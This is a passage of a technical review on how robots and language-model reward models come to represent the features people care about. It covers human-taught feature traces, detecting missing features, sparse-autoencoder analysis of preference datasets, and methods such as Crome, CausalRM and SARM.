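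Learning from raw observations also takes a lot of effort, since a robot may need thousands of demonstrations for each task. People have to build features and graphs and keep adding to them. Embeddings often depend on practice tasks, such as predicting how a scene will change, and designers have to invent tasks that happen to teach the network what people care about. The claim about effort is therefore more convincing as a claim about where the effort goes than about how much is needed.

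Few experiments have measured alignment directly. The review describes one in which Tucker and colleagues found that an embedding trained partly on human task data was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, features that people taught one at a time produced a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. Embeddings learned without human guidance sometimes did significantly worse than raw observations. The experiments compare errors rather than hours of work, and none includes graphs.

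### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can look for missing features in the way people's behaviour fails to make sense to it. Reward learning commonly assumes that a person picks better actions more often, but not always:

P(path) ∝ exp(β · R(path))

R is the reward the robot attributes to her, and β is how consistently she acts on it. With β at 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best path. The earlier prediction that the owner takes the detour 62% of the time assumed a β of 1. With β at 4 it would be 88%. Many methods fix β at 1, but a robot can instead estimate β from what she does and use the estimate as a measure of its confidence in its features. If no reward built from those features makes her action look sensible, the estimate is low.

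Suppose the owner pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out how the push changes the rest of its path and what feature values the new path has. It then calculates the smallest push that would have led to the same feature values. If her push was about that small, it was an efficient way to change something the robot tracks. If a much smaller push would have done, she was probably trying to change something else. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

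β = k / (2c · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the features, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and c is how much people mind the effort.

Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 10 and the owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with a squared force of 4. The push changes neither the cup's height nor its tilt, so for a robot that tracks only those features, the smallest push with the same effect is no push at all, and β is about 0.09. If the robot also tracked the distance to the laptop, the smallest push with the same effect might have a squared force of 3.9, and β would be 3.5. In their experiments with a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues had the robot ask for help when β fell below 0.1, a threshold they did not tune much. With that threshold, the first robot would ask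 for help and the second would adjust its weights.

The formula subtracts one effort from the other, so it gives a high β to any gentle push, even one that no feature explains. With the figures above, a push with a squared force below 3.5 would never lead to a question.

Disagreement between networks is another sign of trouble. A designer trains several networks in the same way from different random starting points. Where their predictions differ, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Bobu and Peng (2022) write in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that once the robot detects a possible problem, it can ignore the person's input, learn from it only a little, or stop and ask.

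Both signs are hard to interpret. A clumsy push also lowers β, so a robot cannot tell from one push whether the person was clumsy or a feature is missing. More pushes would average out the clumsiness, but a robot holding the coffee has to react before it can collect them.

### When the wrong feature explains the behaviour

More seriously, the robot's existing features may explain the behaviour by accident. In the earlier example, the straight path scored 1.0 on uprightness and the detour 0.8. Suppose the robot tracks only uprightness, and the owner takes the detour nine times in ten to protect her laptop. With β at 1, a weight of −11 on uprightness predicts that rate. Because the fit is good, it doesn't reveal that a feature is missing, and the robot wrongly infers that the owner prefers her coffee tilted.

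Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion and expect it most when a representation is very expressive, because it can then explain almost anything. They think only further input can expose the mistake. If the owner later carries a cup across an empty table and keeps it level, no single weight on uprightness fits both days. Prior knowledge could help sooner. If the designer had ruled out negative weights on uprightness, no permitted weight would have given the detour more than a 50% chance, and her behaviour would have looked suspicious from the beginning. Checking for disagreement between networks can miss the mistake too, since networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree.

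In Soares's 2015 proposal, the system searches its model of the world for dimensions about which its training data contain little information and asks people about those, rather than waiting for behaviour it can't explain. A robot that had only seen tilted cups on detours around laptops could ask whether its owner cared about the tilt or the laptop. This could catch a mistake that checking the robot's confidence would miss, as long as the robot's model includes the laptop.

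Training data leave nearly everything unspecified. Soares imagines a system that spends one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the human-shaped things need to have brains only after its programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to people which of these questions matters, but he knew of no rule that would make the system ask it first.

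Children do something similar when they learn words. A child who hears "horse" applied to three different horses doesn't seriously consider that it means any animal. If it did, and one in ten animals around her were a horse, three examples picked at random would all be horses only once in a thousand times. The examples fit "all horses except one breed" just as well as "horse", but that would be an odd meaning for a common word. A system that chose its questions well would need a similar sense of which distinctions people are likely to draw, which is part of what it is trying to learn from them.

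### A missing feature or a misplaced one

Low confidence doesn't always mean a feature is missing. The robot may have learned to stay away from the laptop while the laptop stood in one place, without learning that the feature should move with the laptop. If the robot requested a new feature every time an object moved, its list of features would grow without limit, and so would the number of spurious correlations it could learn.

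Lourenço and colleagues propose a test to tell the two cases apart. When none of its features explains a push, the robot shifts both its original path and the corrected path in its calculations by the distance an object has moved since training. It then checks whether one of its features would have explained the push there. If so, the robot attaches that feature to the object's new position. If no feature explains the push anywhere, it asks the person to teach a new one.

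They worked through one case on a simulated seven-joint arm that had learned features for a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on the original and corrected paths, so neither explained the push. When the robot shifted both paths to where the laptop had been in training, the laptop feature totaled 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero on both. This suggested that the push was meant to avoid the laptop, so the robot moved the laptop feature.

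This is a demonstration, not a test with users. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time and that the robot knows which objects have moved, although the robot could instead try each object in turn. It covers features that are right but in the wrong place. Bobu and Peng describe another case, in which the robot has learned a feature badly from too few examples. The robot should then ask for more examples of that feature, but Lourenço and colleagues leave recognising this case to later work.

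### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, the person has to teach it that feature. She could score thousands of arm positions by how close each is to the laptop, but this would be tedious, and people are unreliable at giving such scores. Demonstrations are less tedious, but each one mixes information about which features matter with information about how to trade them off.

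In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues separate the two. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person teaches each feature with a few "feature traces". To teach closeness to the laptop, she places the gripper directly above it and then guides the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that closeness was highest at the start and never rose after that. She doesn't have to give numbers, and the movement doesn't have to be a sensible way to do any task.

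Each state in a trace should have a feature value at least as high as every later state, so a trace of n states yields n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. A trace of 31 states, the average in the experiments, yields 465 pairs from a single movement of the arm. These pairs are not separate judgements, because the order of neighbouring states determines the rest.

A small neural network then learns to reproduce the order, using the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The order within each trace does not determine how values compare across traces, since one trace could run from 9 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 0. The method therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, and it trains the network to predict 50% when comparing any two starting points or any two end points. Ten traces of average length give 4,650 ordered pairs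 but only 90 of these equal pairs. To give the equal pairs more influence on training, Bobu and colleagues repeated each one five times and gave errors on them ten times the weight. If a trace can't start at the top or end at the bottom of the range, the person can say, for example, that it starts at 50%.

The robot learns the weights afterwards. If a push revealed the gap, the robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. With weights read as penalties, it applies the rule

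new weight = old weight − α · (feature total after the push − feature total before it)

where α sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the total for closeness to the laptop from 5 to 3 and α is 0.1, the penalty on closeness rises by 0.2. A robot that starts with no features at all learns them one by one, and a few demonstrations then settle the weights.

### How well taught features worked

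In Bobu and colleagues' first experiment, a teacher who knew how the algorithm worked taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. The features were height above the table, cup tilt, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in positions not included in training, closeness to a person (which counted for more in front of them than at their side), and passing over or between two objects. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The two-object feature needed more, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

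Twelve people from the campus then taught three of these features, using ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they worked in a simulator and dragged the arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference between their features and the expert's was not statistically significant, but with only 12 people this doesn't show that they were equally good. All 12 had a technical background. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people who dislike what a robot does can identify the feature responsible.

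The main comparison was with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from raw input and demonstrations. In one set of tests, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. In the other, it had none, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. The table shows which method learned a reward closer to the true one.

| What the robot lacked | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by the 12 users |
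|---|---|---|
| One feature | Taught features, with every amount of data | Taught features |
| All features | Taught features, though the rival caught up when the reward had only one feature | No reliable difference |

The deep method had more data. In the largest test, it received 30 demonstrations averaging 64 states each, about 1,900 states in all, while the robot with taught features received 30 traces and three demonstrations, about 1,100 states. When one feature was missing, more demonstrations did not consistently improve the deep method, and its results varied a lot depending on which demonstrations it received.

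The important exception is in the lower right cell, where a reward combining three slightly wrong features did no better than one with no taught features. The comparison put the users at a disadvantage, since the deep method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm while the users worked with a mouse. Bobu and colleagues expect better results with physical teaching. But the tests also favored the method, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of exactly the features that somebody had taught or built in. In a home, the owner might teach only three of the five features her preferences depend on.

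Some features may also be hard to convey by moving a robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which is too abstract for most people to know where to start a trace, and strict limits, where the feature's value jumps instead of falling gradually.

### Correlated inputs

Learning a feature from raw input can fail in the same way as learning a reward from raw input. The full description of the arm and its surroundings contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant because the joints' angles determine their positions. Networks trained on all 97 frequently learned spurious correlations. Bobu and colleagues cut the input to 27 numbers for positions and nine for the gripper's orientation, but still found training surprisingly hard. In their main results, they therefore gave each network either the positions or the orientation, whichever suited the feature.

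Somebody who knows the feature can make that choice, but a robot in a home may lack information about which inputs are relevant. They tried a rule that briefly trains a network on each group of inputs, using half of the traces, and keeps the group that better predicts the other half. The rule picked the right group about 85% of the time, and picking the wrong one made the learned feature worse. For the feature with two objects, the network missed fine detail when given all 27 positions but learned it when given only the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects.

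The method reduces the need for hand-written features, but someone still has to narrow down the input. Bobu and colleagues say it needs more work before it can handle camera images, which contain many thousands of numbers.

### Learning features from ranked videos

Later methods for images use people's answers about whole behaviours instead of teaching one feature at a time. In 2023, Bobu, Liu and colleagues published a method that fits an embedding to people's answers about which behaviours are similar. According to the review by Bobu and colleagues, these embeddings were usually better aligned than raw observations or embeddings learned without human input, but they did poorly when people had answered too few questions.

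In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) work directly from camera images. A person ranks three videos of a robot, and training adjusts an existing vision network so that it places the best video closer to the second-best than to the worst. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this order, with the negative distance to the best video in place of the reward. If the second-best video is at a distance of 1 from the best and the worst is at a distance of 3, the probability is 88%.

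Suppose the worst video looks almost like the best, except that an object crosses a part of the table the person wants left clear. To fit the ranking, the network has to give that small difference more weight than all the visible differences she doesn't care about.

The method measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. The reward uses the same matching, so a robot scores well when its frames are close to those of a video the person likes. The method therefore uses all of her rankings to learn the features, rather than to train a separate network that predicts rewards.

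In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. After 150 rankings, robots trained on this reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. When a network predicted the reward directly from the same rankings, robots trained on its reward succeeded about 10% of the time. That network did better with 300 rankings but still much worse than the new method. With only 25 rankings, the new method reached about 45%. The next table shows how closely each learned reward followed the true one over 100 videos, where 1 means the two rewards ranked all the moments of a video in the same order and 0 means no relation.

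| Task | Features fitted to rankings | Reward predicted directly | Best vision network without rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing objects together | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| The same task on a different make of arm | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Pushing among distracting objects | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

In the last task, the person cared about the objects' shape, and colour was a distraction. Existing vision networks did badly throughout, even one trained on images of the task, so good general vision was not enough to identify what this person wanted. Tian and colleagues also examined which parts of the image each network relied on. The direct predictor tended to use irrelevant areas, while the fitted features concentrated on the objects and the goal.

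A simulated person who applied the true reward gave all the rankings in these experiments. The method also used ten expert demonstrations to build its reward, which a direct predictor does not need, so the number of rankings understates the human effort. The robots' controllers received the exact positions of the objects and used the images only for the reward.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested the method with real robot arms and real people. The tasks were picking up a bag of chips, picking up a cup and putting a fork in a bowl. For the chips, the robot had learned from data in which many people controlled the arm, and it squeezed the middle of the bag, which could crush them. The user wanted it to hold the bag by the edge. Collecting 200 rankings for one such task took about a day. Tian and colleagues instead fitted the features to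 20 human rankings, used the resulting reward to generate many artificial rankings, and trained the robot on those. They report that this took a fifth of the human rankings otherwise needed, and that the robot then picked up the bag by its edges.

These results favour the weak claim over the strong one. The network's numbers change with where the gripper holds the bag, but none of them has a name, so a user could find out whether the robot had learned about edges only by watching it pick up a bag of chips.

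### Putting features into words

Language could provide the names. Bobu and Peng describe a model that places words for emotions, such as "happy" and "sad", in a space with three dimensions from social psychology: how pleasant the emotion is, how aroused the person is, and how much in control the person is. A person can then tell a robot in ordinary words how its movements should come across. Because all the words share these dimensions, feedback about one emotion helps the robot with the others, including those it has had no feedback on. This works because psychologists had already found suitable dimensions for emotions, but nobody has done the same for everything a person might want from a robot in her kitchen.

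Without ready-made dimensions, a robot can use a language model to connect a person's words to its own features, as Hwang and colleagues did with the reasons people gave for their choices. The owner could also use a single sentence to settle some cases that movement leaves unclear, such as the robot's uncertainty about the laptop in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. But she would have to know that the robot was uncertain, and it won't be if its existing features happen to explain her behaviour.

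Words also leave out details. "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't specify how far. A trace that ends where the owner feels comfortable shows the distance but doesn't name the feature, so the two kinds of teaching complement each other.

Bobu and colleagues also suggest that, before starting work, the robot show the person example situations labelled with its current estimate of her features. She could then see, for example, that it rates a cup above the keyboard as no worse than a cup above the bare table. In the study with 12 users, they displayed each learned feature as a coloured cloud of points around the arm, and they suggest that a person could use such a picture to accept or reject a feature. This is practical for a few features in three-dimensional space. An embedding of camera images would first have to be translated into something a person can look at, and an error in the translation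 could hide the missing feature.

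## Features in the preference data that train language models

Language models raise the same translation problem on a larger scale. Developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, using a reward model that learns from those choices to score answers. To find out what raises an answer's score, researchers have to infer the features from the preference data or from the reward model's internal numbers.

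### From many comparisons to one score

A reward model for text usually starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. In the standard design, described in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the body of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts both parts with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then use the score as the reward for training a language model, or they have the model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest.

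The score doesn't show which features produced it. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is correct and uses bullet points, while the other is wrong and uses paragraphs. The reward model scores the correct answer 2 points higher, which predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The table shows three ways of dividing those 2 points between correctness and formatting (all the figures are invented). It also shows what each division predicts when people choose between a correct answer in paragraphs and a wrong one in bullet points.

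| Points for being correct | Points for bullet points | Predicted chance that people choose the correct answer in paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% |

All three rewards fit the training pairs equally well. A reader can't tell them apart by the weights in the last layer, because the numbers those weights multiply are unlabelled and each may reflect several features at once. High accuracy on similar pairs doesn't distinguish them either. The robots that failed at their tasks had also optimised accurate rewards.

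### What a dataset can measure

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for features in preference data before any reward model is trained on it. To create a preference dataset, somebody writes a prompt, language models usually produce the candidate answers, and a person picks one. Movva and colleagues call the features on which the candidate answers differ the dataset's measurable preferences. The features that predict which answer people pick are its expressed preferences.

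As an invented example, take a thousand pairs of hotel recommendations. Some hotels are cheaper than others, but every answer is polite. If the reward is a weighted sum of politeness (p) and cheapness (c), the Bradley-Terry prediction for answers A and B depends only on

w1·(pA − pB) + w2·(cA − cB)

The first bracket is zero in every pair, so a politeness weight of 5, 0 or −5 gives the same predictions. Neither more labels nor more careful annotators can correct a wrong weight. The developer would have to add some rude answers, just as the robot's teacher had to move the laptop.

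A feature can also vary without affecting people's choices much. In 12% of pairs in the Community Alignment dataset, one response says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances, while the other gives a definite recommendation. This difference changes a response's chance of being chosen by only 1 percentage point.

How developers generate answers strongly affects which preferences they can measure. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with a contentious question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four answers reflecting diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they raise environmental issues. A developer can check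 how answers differ before paying anyone to label them.

### Extracting features from pairs of answers

Movva and colleagues' method has three steps. The first uses an existing text model to turn each answer into an embedding, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The result contains information about how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this difference in a more readable form. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the numbers in the code are zero for any one input. With 32 features, the rebuilt version of a difference e is roughly

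e ≈ z1·d1 + ... + z32·d32

Each d is a direction the network has learned from the whole dataset, and each z measures how strongly answers A and B differ in that direction. A positive z means that A has more of the feature, and a negative z means that B does. On average, about 4 of the 32 values are nonzero. In a batch of 100 pairs, training keeps the 400 largest of the 3,200 values and sets the rest to zero, so a pair that differs in many ways can keep more than four nonzero values. This limit favours directions that recur in many pairs, such as bullet points versus paragraphs. Longer codes produced more redundant features and hardly improved predictions of people's choices.

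In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the second model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. This is a low bar, because a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass if the correction for multiple tests covers 32 features. Movva and colleagues accept that a short description rarely captures a feature fully, and recommend reading examples with a range of values.

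The third step estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·length difference)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the data. If β is 0.5, raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 1.65, which raises a 50% chance to 62%. The formula holds length fixed because people often favour longer answers, and the regression would otherwise attribute part of that effect to any feature common in long answers.

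The method doesn't hold the other features fixed when it measures one. If answers with headings also tend to be more thorough, it attributes some of people's preference for thoroughness to the headings. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of the features cause people's choices, but that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it is causal. The method is therefore more useful for anticipating what a reward model might learn than for explaining why people approve of an answer.

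### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested the features by applying the method separately to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and programming. They used AUC, the area under the curve, to measure how well the features predict people's choices. If one pair is drawn at random from those in which people preferred answer A, and another from those in which they preferred answer B, AUC is the chance that the predictor gives A a higher probability in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

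The sparse features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices. They achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could include features that matter greatly in a few pairs.

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. The method never uses these explanations, so they provide a separate check. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The difference is substantial, but the matching was lenient, given how often inactive features matched. People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable.

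### What people's choices reward

The next table lists some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found. HH-RLHF is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic about helpful and harmless answers, and Arena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Each change is in percentage points, with length held fixed.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in predicted win rate | Share of pairs |
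|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

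Preferences conflict across the datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while Arena's visitors penalised refusals more than any other feature. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several such datasets, and a single reward fitted to the mixture may average these preferences or mainly reflect those in the larger dataset.

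The sustainability result probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant content rather than indifference to the environment. Three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who want to reduce their emissions. The extracted feature can't distinguish relevant mentions of sustainability from irrelevant ones because it comes only from the two answers. Including the prompt in the embeddings did not improve prediction, but a reader needed the prompt to interpret this feature.

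Training on HH-RLHF could cause a similar mistake. The dataset's annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions and disliked expressions of uncertainty. They may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn never to express uncertainty. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

### Acting on the features

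Once a feature has a name, a developer can correct the labels associated with it. In the Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one answer refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. The researchers found no significant loss on the other parts of the test.

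The gain is large, though the new model still got more than half the safety questions wrong. The data showed accurately that visitors voted against refusals, but the researchers had to decide that those votes were a bad guide to how a model should behave. Arena also uses the votes to rank chatbots. Reversing the labels moved 16 of the 30 models in its ranking by at least 50 points on its Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

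Named features also let a developer choose which individual differences to respect. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They fitted a separate weight on this feature for each person. With 16 conversations per person, this raised AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but the weights on all other features, including political ones, stayed the same, which avoids one way of creating an echo chamber. This is a practical argument for the strong claim that features should be explicit, since a person who adjusts an unnamed number in an embedding cannot know what else will change.

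Features in the data matter only if training picks them up. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* using UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They froze a language model and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken features from a sparse autoencoder to fit the preferences. They then cancelled the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

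| | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without its changes to features for ethics, safety and honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its changes to features for style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The add-on relied much more on style than on honesty or safety. This result depends on an automatic sorting of the features, which agreed only moderately with human sorting. The add-on also had different side effects from ordinary preference training. In the larger model, it reduced the score on a set of school mathematics problems from about 76% to zero, while ordinary training left the score at about 78%. The experiment shows that a model can fit these preferences largely through style, but ordinary training may fit them differently.

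### Rewriting answers to separate the features

Reversing labels works for a feature that someone has found and judged harmful. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to remove spurious features without first identifying them. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes of a good answer to a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The same model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might add a factual error to an explanation of the moon's phases but keep the length and tone the same. The reward model learns to score the accurate version higher.

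A rewrite can still change other things, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If the question is now how to poach an egg, both explanations of the moon are useless, and Crome labels them a tie. For a score difference Δ, the training penalty on a tie is

−½·[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives points for length would make the scores unequal and incur a larger penalty, even though no one specified that length was irrelevant.

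Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the RewardBench benchmark that each model ranked correctly. All are Bradley-Terry reward models with nine billion parameters.

| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26 | 97.21 | 96.28 |
| Difficult chat | 58.85 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
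| Safety | 69.30 | 73.13 | 84.05 |
| Reasoning | 91.17 | 94.35 | 95.70 |
| Average | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM is in safety, and it does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Another test used questions and answers altered in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the unaltered benchmark, while RRM's was about 22% lower, so much of Crome's advantage was there before the alterations.

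Crome uses a language model to choose which attributes to treat as causal. If the model leaves out something people care about, none of the rewrites will train the reward model on it, and if it lists something people don't care about, training will reward that too. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker language model choosing the attributes and writing the answers. Crome still beat RRM on average, by 85.15% to 82.53% in the version that compares answers directly, but it had reached 87.84% with the stronger model, so the choice of model matters to some degree.

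The tie labels can also be wrong. If one of two explanations of the moon insults the reader, most people would still prefer the other, even as a reply to a question about eggs. Crome's high safety scores suggest that these errors did little damage on the benchmark, but the method assumes that every quality that matters depends on the question.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the errors in the learned weights grow only slowly with the number of spurious features. They assume that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. In practice, making an answer clearer can also make it longer, which breaks the second assumption and is why the ties are needed.

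### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning* changes the reward model rather than the data. Its method, CausalRM, converts each answer's embedding into two lists of numbers, one meant for causal features and one for everything else. The reward depends only on the causal list. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the other list, while training adjusts that list to make those predictions fail. The two lists together must contain enough information to rebuild the embedding, so the second list can hold the irrelevant details. A penalty limits how much information the causal list contains.

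On unfamiliar mathematics problems, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, against 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. On unfamiliar dialogues, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Language models trained on CausalRM's rewards solved 74.0% of familiar kinds of mathematics problem, compared with 67.8% for those trained on the ordinary model's rewards.

In the most direct test of a spurious feature, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training dialogues and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on data in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

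CausalRM separates causal features from the rest by whether they predict people's choices, without a person or language model naming them. This is a poor criterion for telling a cause from a correlate. If the stock phrase used in the test was added to each answer independently, someone could choose the answer containing it, guess when both or neither contained it, and be right 80% of the time in training. The ordinary reward model was right only 70.6% of the time on clean test dialogues. By this criterion, the phrase counts as causal. CausalRM's limit on information doesn't obviously exclude the phrase, because recording whether it is present takes very little information. The test shows that CausalRM relied on the phrase much less than the ordinary model did, but the training objective doesn't explain why, or whether CausalRM would work as well for a different spurious feature.

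### Reward models built on sparse features

The entries in CausalRM's two lists have no names, so a developer can't tell by reading them whether the phrase is in the wrong list. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose reward is a weighted sum of features that someone can describe. SARM keeps the first half of a language model and feeds that half's activations into a sparse autoencoder already trained on ordinary text. Each feature has one weight, as uprightness did in the coffee example, and training on comparisons sets the weights. GPT-4o describes each feature from passages that activate it.

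SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 72.5 of the best conventional reward model in the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting values, the score fell to 68.4, so the features learned from text did help. They also adjusted the model directly by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. This raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous requests and left the distribution of other scores largely unchanged. However, those other scores combined unsafe answers with answers on unrelated topics, so the comparison could hide an increase among the unsafe ones.

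The feature descriptions are less precise than the reward calculation. A feature that GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, described as derogatory, offensive or illegal content, responds to advice to live frugally and use aliases. A developer who raised the weight on the first feature to encourage ethical behaviour might mostly get more polite closing sentences. The larger version has 65,536 features, with 192 active for each answer, far too many for a person to check quickly. Preference training keeps changing the layers that feed the autoencoder, so a feature may not retain the meaning it had in ordinary text. A large positive weight shows that the model rewards a feature, but it does not explain why people approve of it.

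In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly try to reduce the resources needed to train a reward model. They leave the language model unchanged and count how often each feature of an existing sparse autoencoder is active in preferred and in rejected answers. They keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. A small network turns an answer's position along these 256 directions into a score. This requires training less than 1% as many parameters as training a conventional reward model does.

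This selection rule can pick features that merely correlate with people's preferences as readily as features that cause them. If preferred answers contained more headings, a feature for headings could be among the 128. The table compares the small network's accuracy, in percent, when it receives different inputs from the same language model. The tests cover safety, resistance to hostile prompts and truthfulness.

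| Input | Safety | Hostile prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| All the internal numbers | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions score within three percentage points of the selected ones on every test. Much of the information is therefore available from almost any set of directions, so a high score is weak evidence that the method has found the features behind people's approval.

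Liu and colleagues give a better argument for the selected directions. They used each reward model to filter preference pairs that a language model had generated, then trained the language model on the remaining pairs. Filtering with the selected directions led to better results than filtering with all the internal numbers, even though the reward model that used all of them had been slightly more accurate on the original test data. They attribute this to features that remain stable when the answers change. The improvements were 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Repeating the filtering with random directions would show whether the choice of features was responsible.

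## Whether large pretrained models already have the right features

A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing before anyone trains it on preferences. If asked whether the owner would mind coffee on her keyboard, it will say yes. It also gives sensible answers about kindness, harm and consent, although no engineer wrote a feature for any of them. If pretraining already teaches these concepts, there seems to be little reason to specify features or teach them one at a time.

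When a language model gives a sensible answer, three questions remain open: whether the model contains a feature that tracks what people care about, whether anyone can locate that feature well enough to build an objective on it, and whether the objective that training produces uses it. People who disagree about how much language models have helped are often answering different questions.

### Natural abstractions

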